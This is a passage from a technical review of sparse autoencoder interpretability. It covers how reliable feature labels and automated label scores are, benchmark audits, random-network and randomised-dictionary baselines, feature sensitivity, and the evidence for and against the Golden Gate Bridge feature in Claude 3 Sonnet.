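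The shared label is a problem for claims about one particular feature. McCann points out that "the model uses a plural nouns feature to choose the verb" could refer to any of 101 features. Every feature already has a number and a location, so researchers can give those alongside the label. Deciding whether the 101 features belong in one class is harder. A researcher could switch them off one at a time and see whether the model makes the same mistakes each time, but McCann's analysis uses only the labels.

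The paper's corpus sizes also need checking. McCann reports 470 labelled features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate removed. That should leave 746 features, but the analysis uses 722. The paper's percentages fit 722, so perhaps McCann removed more duplicates than the text mentions. The main result, that 82.1 per cent of features share a label with at least one other, would fall only to 79.5 per cent even if all 24 missing features had unique labels. McCann has released the data and code, so anyone can trace the discrepancy.

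### Fewer labels, more agreement

Giving every rater the same short list is the obvious way to standardise feature labels, but it limits how precisely a label can identify a feature. If the list has k labels, a label supplies at most log₂ k bits on average, however carefully people apply it. With two labels, the maximum is one bit, reached only if each label covers half the features. For McCann's 722 features, that would leave 361 candidates, or 8.5 of the original 9.5 bits of uncertainty.

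Merging labels never reduces raw agreement, because two raters who chose the same label before will still match afterwards, and it never adds information. Its effect on kappa depends on which labels are merged. For example, two raters might each sort 100 features into four labels, using each label 25 times. They always agree on whether a feature is for singular or plural words, but agree only 60 per cent of the time on whether it is for nouns in general or only for sentence subjects.

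| List of labels | Agreement | Kappa | Bits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural nouns, plural subjects, singular nouns, singular subjects | 60% | 0.47 | 2 |
| plural, singular | 100% | 1.00 | 1 |
| nouns, subjects | 60% | 0.20 | 1 |

Raters could get a high kappa by using only the labels "plural" and "singular", but these labels omit a distinction that affects which verb the model predicts. In "The athlete that the managers like", the noun nearest the missing verb is plural, but the subject is singular. A feature that responds to any plural noun would favour "do", while one that tracks the subject would favour "does". Raters who label both features "plural" will agree perfectly, but they won't be able to tell from the label which feature helps the model choose the correct verb.

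A short list of labels can still be useful if the user only needs to find the features in one class. Suppose the two labels are "deception" and "other", and "deception" applies to seven of the 722 features. The list supplies only about 0.08 bits per feature on average, because nearly every feature is "other". Yet an auditor looking for deception features has only seven to examine, provided the labels are right. McCann's measure of information is therefore a poor guide to how useful a list is for an audit.

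The choice of labels on the list also matters. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers from outside the project to describe features in their own words, and noticed that these annotators often named a topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns". A list that included grammatical labels would probably have made the annotators more consistent and more accurate, but a list of topics might have led them to agree on the wrong answer.

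A label could also have two parts, a class from a fixed list and a qualifier in the rater's own words. Raters could then report their agreement on the class separately and still keep the details on which they differ. The hand-written labels already come close to this where a note adds "algebra contexts" to "plural nouns".

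## Do automated label scores repeat, and what do they measure?

Language models write most feature labels and also score them, usually once, on a single set of passages. Researchers use the scores to choose which features to study and to compare sparse autoencoder designs. Both uses assume that a second run would give similar scores and that a high score means the feature captures something the network has learned, but evidence has cast doubt on both assumptions.

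### The same feature on new passages

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether scores repeat, using features from the small language model Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. In each experiment they changed only one part of the labelling procedure. First they varied the source of the passages, using the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and code from GitHub. Then, using only the Pile, they drew five random samples of ten passages from the 100 on which a feature was most active, and labelled and scored the feature afresh for each sample. They also had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini write labels from the same ten passages, and they scored three paraphrases of each label. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

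The study used detection, fuzzing, simulation and a score called purity, which is high if the feature is most active on passages that fit its label. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. The first figure in each pair is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation | Purity |
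|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random sample | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.02 / −0.05 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Labelling model | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection scores stay similar when a different model writes the labels, but not when the labels are based on a new sample of passages. Two models that read the same ten passages are both influenced by whatever is unusual about them, like two clinicians at a joint interview. If seven of the ten come from tax forms, both models may write "tax forms". The gap between the two ICCs suggests that the choice of passages produced about 57 per cent of the variance in scores on Pythia and 78 per cent on Apertus. These estimates are rough because the two experiments used different features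 and different methods of choosing passages.

The ICC is low partly because the features' detection scores hardly differed. In both experiments they averaged a little over 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Each test used ten passages on which the feature was active and ten on which it wasn't, so one changed judgement moves a score by 0.05. A typical feature was therefore only one judgement away from the average. The low ICC means that detection scores were of little use for telling features apart, not that they changed wildly. This probably also explains why, on Apertus, a new text collection (0.41) seems to reduce reliability less than a new sample from the same collection (0.07), since the scores were almost three times as spread out in the first experiment.

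Simulation scores varied widely. For one Pythia feature, three of the five samples led to the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Researchers can't detect this kind of instability by checking whether the labels stay similar.

Average simulation scores varied more between samples than noise in individual features can explain, since that noise should mostly cancel out over 150 or more features. Pythia's average was 0.52 for one sample and −0.12 for another, and the five samples came out in the same order on Apertus as they did on Pythia, with nearly the same averages. Something must have shifted all the scores in a sample at once, perhaps the way the program put the test passages together. The ICC counts such a shift as error, so it may exaggerate how much the features changed rank. They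 did change rank, though, since the ten features with the best simulation scores in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another no more than random lists would. Two random lists of ten from Pythia's 239 features share only 0.4 features on average.

Using more passages would make the scores more reliable. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, detection scores would reach a reliability of 0.7 if averaged over 11 samples of ten passages on Pythia, and over 31 such samples on Apertus.

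Fuzzing did badly even when only the wording changed, although its score is supposed to depend on meaning. Its averages were between 0.51 and 0.57, so there was little difference to rank. Fuzzing had agreed best with human ratings in the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, so this version of the test may be partly responsible for the poor result.

### When a feature depends on the corpus

A low ICC across text collections is harder to interpret, because the feature may behave differently in each collection. A feature active on comments in computer code would correctly get a low score on Wikipedia. One Pythia feature got a label about bacteria and infection from the Pile and one about computer viruses from GitHub. Both labels may be right if the feature responds to infection in a broad sense.

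Van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation can't be the whole explanation, because scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The argument is good, but the overlap they quote for this pair, 0.68 times chance, equals their Pythia average over all pairs of collections, so that figure may not be specific to this pair.

Scores can also be stable when labels are not. One Apertus feature received four different labels, depending on the text collection used: headings and titles for the Pile, physical properties of objects for C4, attributing statements to people for Wikipedia, and assembly language for GitHub. Nobody who saw only one of these labels would guess the other three, yet their simulation scores ranged only from 0.68 to 0.82. The researchers present this as an example of stability, but it should worry anyone who wants to use the labels, because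 each high score shows only that a label fits passages from one collection.

### What to report with a score

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend scoring features on several random samples before drawing conclusions. If the ICC is below 0.5, or the lists of best features overlap less than twice as much as chance, researchers should treat the results with caution. They also propose a minimum reporting checklist:

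- the name, size and subject matter of the text collection;
- the number of passages and how the researchers selected them;
- the number of independent samples, with a warning if there was only one;
- the name and version of the labelling model;
- at least one measure of stability.

The experiments did not vary the scoring model, an obvious omission because earlier work that the paper cites found that smaller scoring models give lower scores.

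The case for the checklist rests on their finding that choices of procedure together cause more variation in scores than the autoencoder's design does. This comparison is somewhat lopsided because it sets four sources of variation combined against one. In their table for detection on Apertus, the autoencoder's design accounts for 15 per cent of the variation (11 in their text), wording for 13 per cent and the labelling model for 9 per cent. The text collection accounts for the most, at 46 per cent, but researchers comparing two autoencoders can use the same collection for both. Differences between collections are a much bigger problem for anyone comparing scores from different papers.

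### An audit of the standard benchmark

Label scores are one of several measures in SAEBench, the usual set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of these measures in three ways. The first scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The second used artificial activations, built from 16,384 known features, to check whether autoencoders that recovered more of those features got higher scores. The third scored autoencoders repeatedly during training to see whether scores improved and whether they distinguished different designs.

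Two measures, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), failed badly. Both derive from the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a profession classifier. SCR measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when researchers switch off the features most associated with it. TPP measures whether switching off the features for one profession leaves the classifiers for other professions unaffected.

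At the usual setting, which switches off ten features, TPP scores varied between runs by 39 per cent of their average and had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the truth in the artificial data. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at that setting, but it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features switched off, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to get worse scores. Both scores also fell during training at that setting. Chanin recommends against using either score.

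The average label score over 1,000 features repeated well, at 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. This is consistent with the ICCs, because errors in individual scores mostly cancel out in the average. When Chanin rescored the same 1,000 features, the standard deviation of the average was 0.002. If the errors are independent, a single feature's score has a standard deviation of about 0.002 × √1000, or 0.06, which matters to someone who wants to pick the best-labelled features.

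Even average label scores distinguish autoencoders poorly. Chanin trained four autoencoders with deliberately large differences, and the spread between their average label scores was only 1.8 times the fluctuation between successive snapshots of one autoencoder. Picking the best one from a single snapshot would be roughly a coin flip. The benchmark's measures also tended to rank similar autoencoders differently. The average correlation between the measures' rankings was 0.44 for the four very different designs but only 0.08 for four variants of one design. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing, which tests whether a handful of features can classify texts. It uses 113 datasets, while the older version uses five.

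Label scores could not be tested on the artificial data, because those activations have no text to label. But Chanin also deliberately damaged a real dictionary by shuffling the decoder's directions among its features. Chanin left the encoder unchanged, so each feature was active on the same text as before. Another dictionary had random weights but the same number of active features.

| Dictionary | Label score | Sparse probing | SCR | Targeted editing |
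|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.790 | 0.857 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.694 | 0.744 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Targeted editing, from the RAVEL benchmark, tests whether researchers can use features to change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. Shuffling the dictionary ruined performance on this test but left the label scores unchanged, because those scores depend only on when a feature is active. Steering with a feature from the shuffled dictionary would add some other feature's direction, however good the label. SCR scores also reflected the damage, but they are too erratic to use.

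### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested label scores on networks with nothing learned to find. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. One version kept the trained embeddings (the initial vectors for each token), and another randomised these too. They also used the models as they were before training. For each version, they trained sparse autoencoders and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

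The control was a trained model that received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a word had a different embedding each time it appeared. Its fuzzing scores were close to chance. But on the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, whose randomised versions scored relatively low.

A randomised network is useless at predicting text, but its features can still have good labels because it treats the same token in much the same way every time. For example, the word "serendipitous" has its own embedding, which the random weights turn into a similar pattern of activations whenever the word appears. An autoencoder that must rebuild activations from a few features can do so efficiently by giving this pattern its own feature. The labelling model then sees the same word marked in every passage and writes "the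 word 'serendipitous'". The scorer looks for the word and is nearly always right.

The label correctly describes a regularity in the text, but the network has merely passed that regularity along. The control supports this explanation, because the scores collapse when it breaks the link between a word and its vector.

One reply is that the scores measure what they should. A feature for a single word responds to a real pattern in the input, and Heap and colleagues allow that the autoencoder may faithfully describe a very simple computation. On this view, researchers err only when they treat a high score as evidence of learning.

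Other measures do separate trained from randomised networks. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in the later layers of trained networks, where one would expect more abstract features, but stayed low in randomised networks. They also point to earlier studies with different results. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that label scores did distinguish trained from random networks with a single layer, and another group found that autoencoders extracted far more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Structure in chess, such as a knight fork, isn't tied to any one move in the way that "serendipitous" is tied to one token.

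So the result shows that trivial features can produce a high average score, not that features in trained networks are trivial. The score should carry more weight for a label such as "sarcasm", which no list of words can capture, than for one that just names a word. Researchers could check whether a label adds anything by testing whether the scorer does just as well with a list of the feature's most common tokens instead.

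### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of each autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They made three versions of each autoencoder. In the first, the features' directions kept their random starting values throughout training. In the second, the directions could move, but only within about 37 degrees of where they started. In the third, the encoder stayed random, so training could adjust the directions and the activation thresholds but not which patterns each feature responded to.

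These are the headline results, which come mainly from the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. That seems right, but their baselines are less random than they sound. In the two versions with restricted directions, the encoder trains freely, so it still learns what each feature should respond to. Label scores don't depend on the directions, as the shuffled dictionary showed, so it isn't surprising that they stayed high. Training can also shape a direction that must stay within 37 degrees of a random one, contributing up to 36 per cent of its squared length. The editing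 result is more surprising, because editing uses the directions.

Saying that 0.87 matches 0.90 is also slightly generous. The label scores come from single runs, but by Chanin's estimate for a different dictionary, a difference of 0.016 between two single runs is reliable. Chanin's completely random dictionary scored clearly lower than the intact one, 0.69 against 0.79, so training does affect label scores. But 0.69 or 0.87 looks respectable on its own, and papers rarely include a random dictionary for comparison.

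Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, with some far more common than others. Four designs of autoencoder all scored about 71 per cent on reconstruction. Three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost exclusively the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features on every input, found 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent, while another design found only three of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the true features. If real networks resemble the artificial data, autoencoders are most likely to miss the rare features.

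### Texts that a feature misses

Even in a trained network, a feature with an excellent label may be inactive on much of the text that the label describes, and detection tests are poor at revealing this. Suppose a feature labelled "harmful requests" is active on only half of all harmful requests. If one random passage in 1,000 contains a harmful request that the feature missed, a test with ten random passages will include such a request only about 1 per cent of the time. The feature could therefore get a nearly perfect score while missing half of the harmful requests an auditor wants to find.

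Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the problem without using labels. They gave 15 passages on which a feature was active to GPT-4.1-mini and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it is active. They left the label out of the prompt because labels tended to be too general, and texts written with labels activated the features less often.

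They sampled features from a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Most had high sensitivity, but sensitivity correlated only 0.24 with the label score. Of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

A low figure could mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad examples. To check, Tian and colleagues showed people a feature's real passages together with one more text, without revealing where it came from. People rated 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real passages, compared with 83 per cent of passages that had activated it. Because these rates are close, the failures are mostly due to the features rather than to bad examples.

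These 82 features are 6 per cent of the well-labelled ones, but the sample favoured easy cases. It excluded features that were too rare to supply 15 passages or that often stopped activating when the researchers shortened the passages. These exclusions removed 79 per cent of the features in the million-feature dictionaries. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive on algebra because a more specific feature activates instead. An auditor who watches only the general feature would miss the algebra and could easily conclude there was none.

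### Locating the fault

A researcher can't tell from a low score alone whether the feature is incoherent or the label is bad. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that helps researchers decide. Three language models label each feature independently, and each label receives three kinds of score. A researcher then checks whether similar features divide a concept sensibly, whether the labels fit the passages and, if they don't, why not. Each feature receives one of five diagnoses.

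| Diagnosis | What the researcher finds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Retrain the autoencoder |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no common pattern | Filter the feature out |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared spelling or word form | Write new labels |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | Write new labels |
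| Well explained | The labels fit | Keep the feature |

For example, a feature might be active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". If the models label it "personal correspondence", the feature is fine but the labels leave out the misspellings. A new label would fix that, and retraining the autoencoder would be wasted effort.

Nobody can inspect thousands of features this way, so a classifier learns from the researcher's first decisions and extends them to the rest. It also suggests which features to look at next. Three experts tried the system on a dictionary of 16,384 features.

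DECODE treats agreement between labelling models as a sign that a label is reliable, by analogy with researchers who code interviews independently. Kim and colleagues recognise that the models may share biases and therefore add the scores and a human judge. But the scores also come from language models, so the human has to catch any error that all the models make. None of the five diagnoses is designed for an insensitive feature, unless a neighbouring feature picks up the texts it misses. A researcher who sees only passages on which features are active cannot notice the passages they miss.

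### What a high score supports

If a feature labelled "harmful requests" has a detection score of 0.95, someone who knows the label can usually tell passages that strongly activate the feature from random ones, in text like the test sample. That makes the label a good starting point for an investigation. If the score stays high on several fresh samples, a researcher can be more confident that it reflects the feature rather than a lucky choice of passages.

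To say that the feature detects harmful requests in general, the researcher would need to test it on newly written requests and on near misses, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues count correct predictions on unseen passages as moderate evidence for a description, and reserve "stronger" for tests with difficult counterexamples and similar features. To claim that the model learned the concept, the researcher would need to compare it with a randomised network. To claim that the feature makes the model refuse, the researcher would need to change the feature and check whether the model still refuses. A label score can't replace that experiment, since Chanin's shuffled dictionary kept its label score but lost most of its usefulness for editing the model.

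## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: does a labelled feature exist in the model?

The best-known labelled feature is probably the one that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and named after the Golden Gate Bridge. For 24 hours that May, the public could use a version of the model with this feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll if a user asked how to spend $10, and would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day if asked for a love story. Critics have since questioned whether the model contains such a feature, or whether the researchers created it with their method and then named it.

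### What the researchers found

The feature came from the largest of the three dictionaries in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Nearly all the texts that activated it most strongly referred to the bridge. It also activated on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. The researchers then tried the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every language they show, no other feature had a higher average activation.

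Weaker activations were less specific and included other San Francisco landmarks. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated about 1,000 activations from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations received high ratings, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the median text on which the feature is active counts as irrelevant to the bridge on this scale. The researchers suggest that weak activity might reflect low confidence or a related idea, or that the dictionary or the label might be slightly wrong.

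Anthropic's researchers tested the feature's effects by setting it to ten times its maximum strength. When they then asked the model what it was, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. They had chosen the label only from texts that activated the feature, and they steered the model in conversations where the feature was normally inactive, so the effect could easily have failed to match the label. They called the match "compelling evidence" that their labels fit how the model uses its features. Anthropic told the public that it had found "millions of concepts" in the model. In the paper, the researchers were more cautious and acknowledged that they had no ground truth against which to check a dictionary.

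### The charge of reification

*Reify This* (2026), an essay in The Ideas Letter by Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht, accuses interpretability researchers of reification, the fault that Hyman found in psychiatry. The essay itself compares their work with intelligence testing. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt used factor analysis, which summarises many correlated measurements with a few underlying factors. They found one factor common to people's scores on different tests, called it *g*, and took it to be a real thing, general intelligence, that caused the scores.

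The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that factor analysis can extract a factor from any set of variables. The essay suggests trying it on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews. Once the psychometricians had named their factor, they could use it to explain the correlations they had calculated it from, which made it seem even more real.

The essay describes a sparse autoencoder as a modern form of factor analysis that produces a dictionary of factors instead of one. Spearman and Burt had to interpret their findings themselves, but interpretability researchers leave this step to a language model, a practice the essay calls "automated reification". It cites some poor labels from later dictionaries. One feature was active on the word "In", but its label described a space followed by a capital T or D. Another was active on a sentence about Homer but was labelled "numeric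 values and related words".

These examples show that automated labelling can fail badly, but the model may still use a direction that has a bad label. They are also weak evidence about the bridge feature, which the researchers examined in detail themselves. The essay also wrongly says that the researchers kept the feature's numbers from changing in the steering experiment, when they raised them far above their normal range. The critics could have made a better objection, which is that the model's behaviour under such an extreme change may reveal little about how it normally works.

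"The model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature" can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Researchers can find the direction again | New training runs and dictionaries of other sizes |
| The label fits | Texts that activate the feature at every strength, and texts that should activate it but don't |
| The model computes with the feature | Changes to the feature on ordinary text, within its normal range |

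A direction might appear in every training run and still have the wrong label, and a feature with an accurate content label might have no effect on the model's behaviour.

### How an autoencoder differs from factor analysis

Both methods describe data x as a combination of directions, which we can write as x ≈ Af, where the columns of A are the directions and f lists their strengths. Factor analysis has a well-known weakness. For any invertible matrix R,

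Af = (AR)(R⁻¹f)

so the new directions AR fit the data exactly as well as the old ones. From the same test scores, one psychologist can report a general intelligence and another can report separate verbal and spatial abilities. The data cannot settle which is right without some further rule.

A sparse autoencoder adds such a rule by allowing only a few features to be active at once. Suppose activations have two dimensions and come from two true features, only one of which is active at a time. On a graph, the data points form two straight lines through the origin. Any two axes that point in different directions can describe all the points, but only axes that run along the two lines can describe every point with one number each.

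Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) apply a general version of this result in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. If an autoencoder uses a fixed number of features on every input, reconstructs the data almost perfectly, recovers the right strengths and has seen sufficiently varied data, then any other autoencoder that meets the same conditions must learn the same directions, apart from their order and scale. The comparison with factor analysis leaves out this guarantee. But real autoencoders meet these conditions only approximately at best. The Claude dictionaries failed to reconstruct up to 35 per cent of the variance, and nobody can check whether a language model's activations are varied in the way the theorem requires. So we have to test whether real autoencoders learn the same directions when they are trained again.

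### Does the same direction turn up again?

Song and colleagues trained autoencoders several times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. To compare two of the resulting dictionaries, they:

1. Measure the angle between every feature's direction in one dictionary and every feature's direction in the other.
2. Pair the features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity.
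3. Average the similarity over all the pairs.

A pair's similarity is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between its two directions, so the score for n pairs is

(|cos θ₁| + |cos θ₂| + … + |cos θₙ|) / n

A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical except for order, scale and sign. Pairing the features guarantees a score above zero even for unrelated dictionaries, but random directions would give an average of at most about 0.15 in the experiment below.

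Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries from different runs sometimes shared as few as 30 per cent of their features. Song and colleagues later got much better agreement on Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 16,384 features. The TopK design, which fixes the number of active features, scored about 0.80. This is close to a best case, because they had chosen each design's settings to maximise the score. The score is also an average, and common and rare features differ widely in how well they agree.

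| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

A similarity of 0.964 means the two directions are about 15 degrees apart, while 0.514 means they are about 59 degrees apart, too far to count as the same direction. Pairs with more similar directions also had more similar labels. When a language model rated the similarity of each pair's labels from 1 to 10, pairs with a directional similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and those with the least similar directions averaged 1.71. About 83 per cent of pairs were above 0.58, so most of these features would probably get much the same label after a new training run.

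Song and colleagues warn that consistent features can still have plausible but false explanations. Disagreement between runs also does not prove that features are fictitious. In their test on artificial data built from 80 known features, a dictionary of 160 features had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. The extra capacity allowed the autoencoder to represent a true feature in several acceptable ways, which differed from run to run.

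We can't simply apply the 0.80 to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The Claude dictionaries used the older design, which penalises the total strength of the features. In one test on artificial data, this design reached a similarity of 0.63 with the true features, compared with 0.97 for TopK. The bridge is also a fairly rare subject. *Scaling Monosemanticity* analyses only one dictionary of each size, so it cannot show whether a second run would have produced the same feature.

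Its dictionaries of different sizes offer a rough substitute. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* checked 22 safety-related features listed for the smallest dictionary and found related features for only seven in the list for the largest. A reader objected that the published lists were probably incomplete, and bet that a search of the full dictionary would turn up some of the missing features. The objection is reasonable, so the count is weak evidence that the features had disappeared.

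### Splitting, absorption and canonical units

A larger dictionary may divide the same subject differently. The smallest Claude dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. The smallest dictionary also had a feature for popular tourist attractions, which was active on the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel.

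Whether a concept gets its own feature depends on how often it occurs and on the size of the dictionary. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the researchers found that a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature once its frequency in the training data was roughly one divided by the number of working features. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working features to be more likely than not to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The model is the same whichever dictionary the researchers train, so whether the Golden Gate Bridge has a separate feature depends partly on the dictionary.

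Splitting can cause harm through absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one instead of just adding detail to it. The standard example, which Chanin and co-authors described in 2024, is a feature for words that start with S. If the dictionary also has a feature for the word "short", both features should be active on "short". But training rewards the autoencoder for using fewer features, and it can do so by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature. The general feature is then active on "snake" and "silver" but not on "short", although the model itself may treat "short" like any other word that starts with S.

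Some researchers had hoped to find canonical units, a unique and complete list of features that are atomic, meaning that none breaks down into simpler ones. In a 2025 study cited by Song and colleagues, Leask and colleagues tested completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some of the additions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. To test whether features were atomic, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary. It broke a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

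Small dictionaries therefore leave out some features, and large ones include combinations that could be broken down further. Leask and colleagues concluded that researchers should choose a size that suits their purpose. This is a serious problem for listing the concepts in a model, but less of one for claiming that a particular direction exists, because a direction such as the one for Einstein can be real and still be a combination of others.

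### How well labels predict the effects of steering

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's experiments on Llama 3.1, an open model, using public dictionaries of about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. They reproduced the basic result. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Given the words "My favorite drink is", the model continued with a margarita, but with coffee when they turned up the coffee feature.

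Other features were less predictable. In the table, the steering coefficient is the amount of the feature's direction that the researchers added.

| Label | Start of sentence | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | A margarita | Coffee at 5, hot tea at 6 and 8 |
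| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

Each result appears to be a single continuation, generated with some randomness. The tennis feature may have made "tennis" more likely at a coefficient of 1, but not likely enough to appear. If so, the steering was working as the label suggests, and the researchers could have seen this by generating a hundred continuations and counting how often each sport appeared. The pigeon feature is harder to explain this way, because it changed the bird at three strengths and never produced a pigeon.

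In some cases steering exposed a bad label. One feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The direction had a consistent effect that matched the texts that activated it, and only the label was wrong. Another feature, labelled as discussions of climate change, was active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens.

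Ronge and colleagues also tried to tell apart five features in one layer whose labels all mentioned coffee. For each feature they chose ten words or phrases that fitted its label particularly well, such as "WiFi" for the feature on cafés and coffee culture. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have responded to its own list more strongly than the other four features did. Only two of the five did so, and chance would produce one on average. The features might well differ in ways the labels don't describe, just as McCann's 101 "plural nouns" features might.

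Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are not representative, so we can't infer from them how often steering fails. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if anyone plans to rely on steering for safety. That is fair, because a person who depends on a feature needs to know in advance whether steering with it will work, and can't tell this from its label.

### Does the model compute with the feature?

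Anthropic's researchers could steer the model by changing the bridge feature and observe the effect, which makes the feature considerably better supported than Spearman's *g* was. Spearman could not raise a pupil's *g* and see whether the pupil's marks in Latin and arithmetic rose together. The researchers' results also suggest that an arbitrary direction would not have worked as well. In a few cases, they built another direction from the same example texts they had used to find a feature, by subtracting the model's activations on unrelated texts from those on relevant ones. These directions mostly failed to steer the model as intended, even where the feature had succeeded. The researchers caution that the method might work better with more examples.

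The feature is active whenever someone mentions the bridge, but Claude does not normally respond by claiming to be the bridge. So the famous reply in which it did is poor evidence of the feature's everyday role.

Better evidence comes from switching features off while the model reads ordinary text. The researchers gave the model a sentence in which John says that he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and measured its preference for "sad" over "happy". The two features with the largest effects were one for a need to be alone and one for sadness. In another test, the model had to complete a sentence about the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's basketball team. The Bryant and Los Angeles Lakers features had the largest effects, while the California feature, which had mattered for a question about a state capital, had little effect. The features were active at their normal strengths, and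 their influence changed with the question much as one would expect from their labels. This is good evidence that the model was computing with something close to what the labels describe. The researchers say that other prompts gave less interesting results.

Researchers could run the same test on the bridge feature by asking the model which famous bridge crosses the entrance to San Francisco Bay, switching off the feature and checking whether the correct answer becomes less likely. A drop would show that the model uses the feature for this question. If nothing changed, the result would be ambiguous, because several features carry overlapping information. The five most active features on the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge" were the bridge feature and features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases that contain "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks.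 The model might still answer correctly using the other four. Researchers would then need to switch the features off in groups, and might conclude that the model's unit is the group rather than the single feature.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Few people now dispute that language models represent some things as directions. The strong feature hypothesis holds that a model represents everything it knows this way, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. If this were true, a complete list of labelled features would be a complete description of the model.

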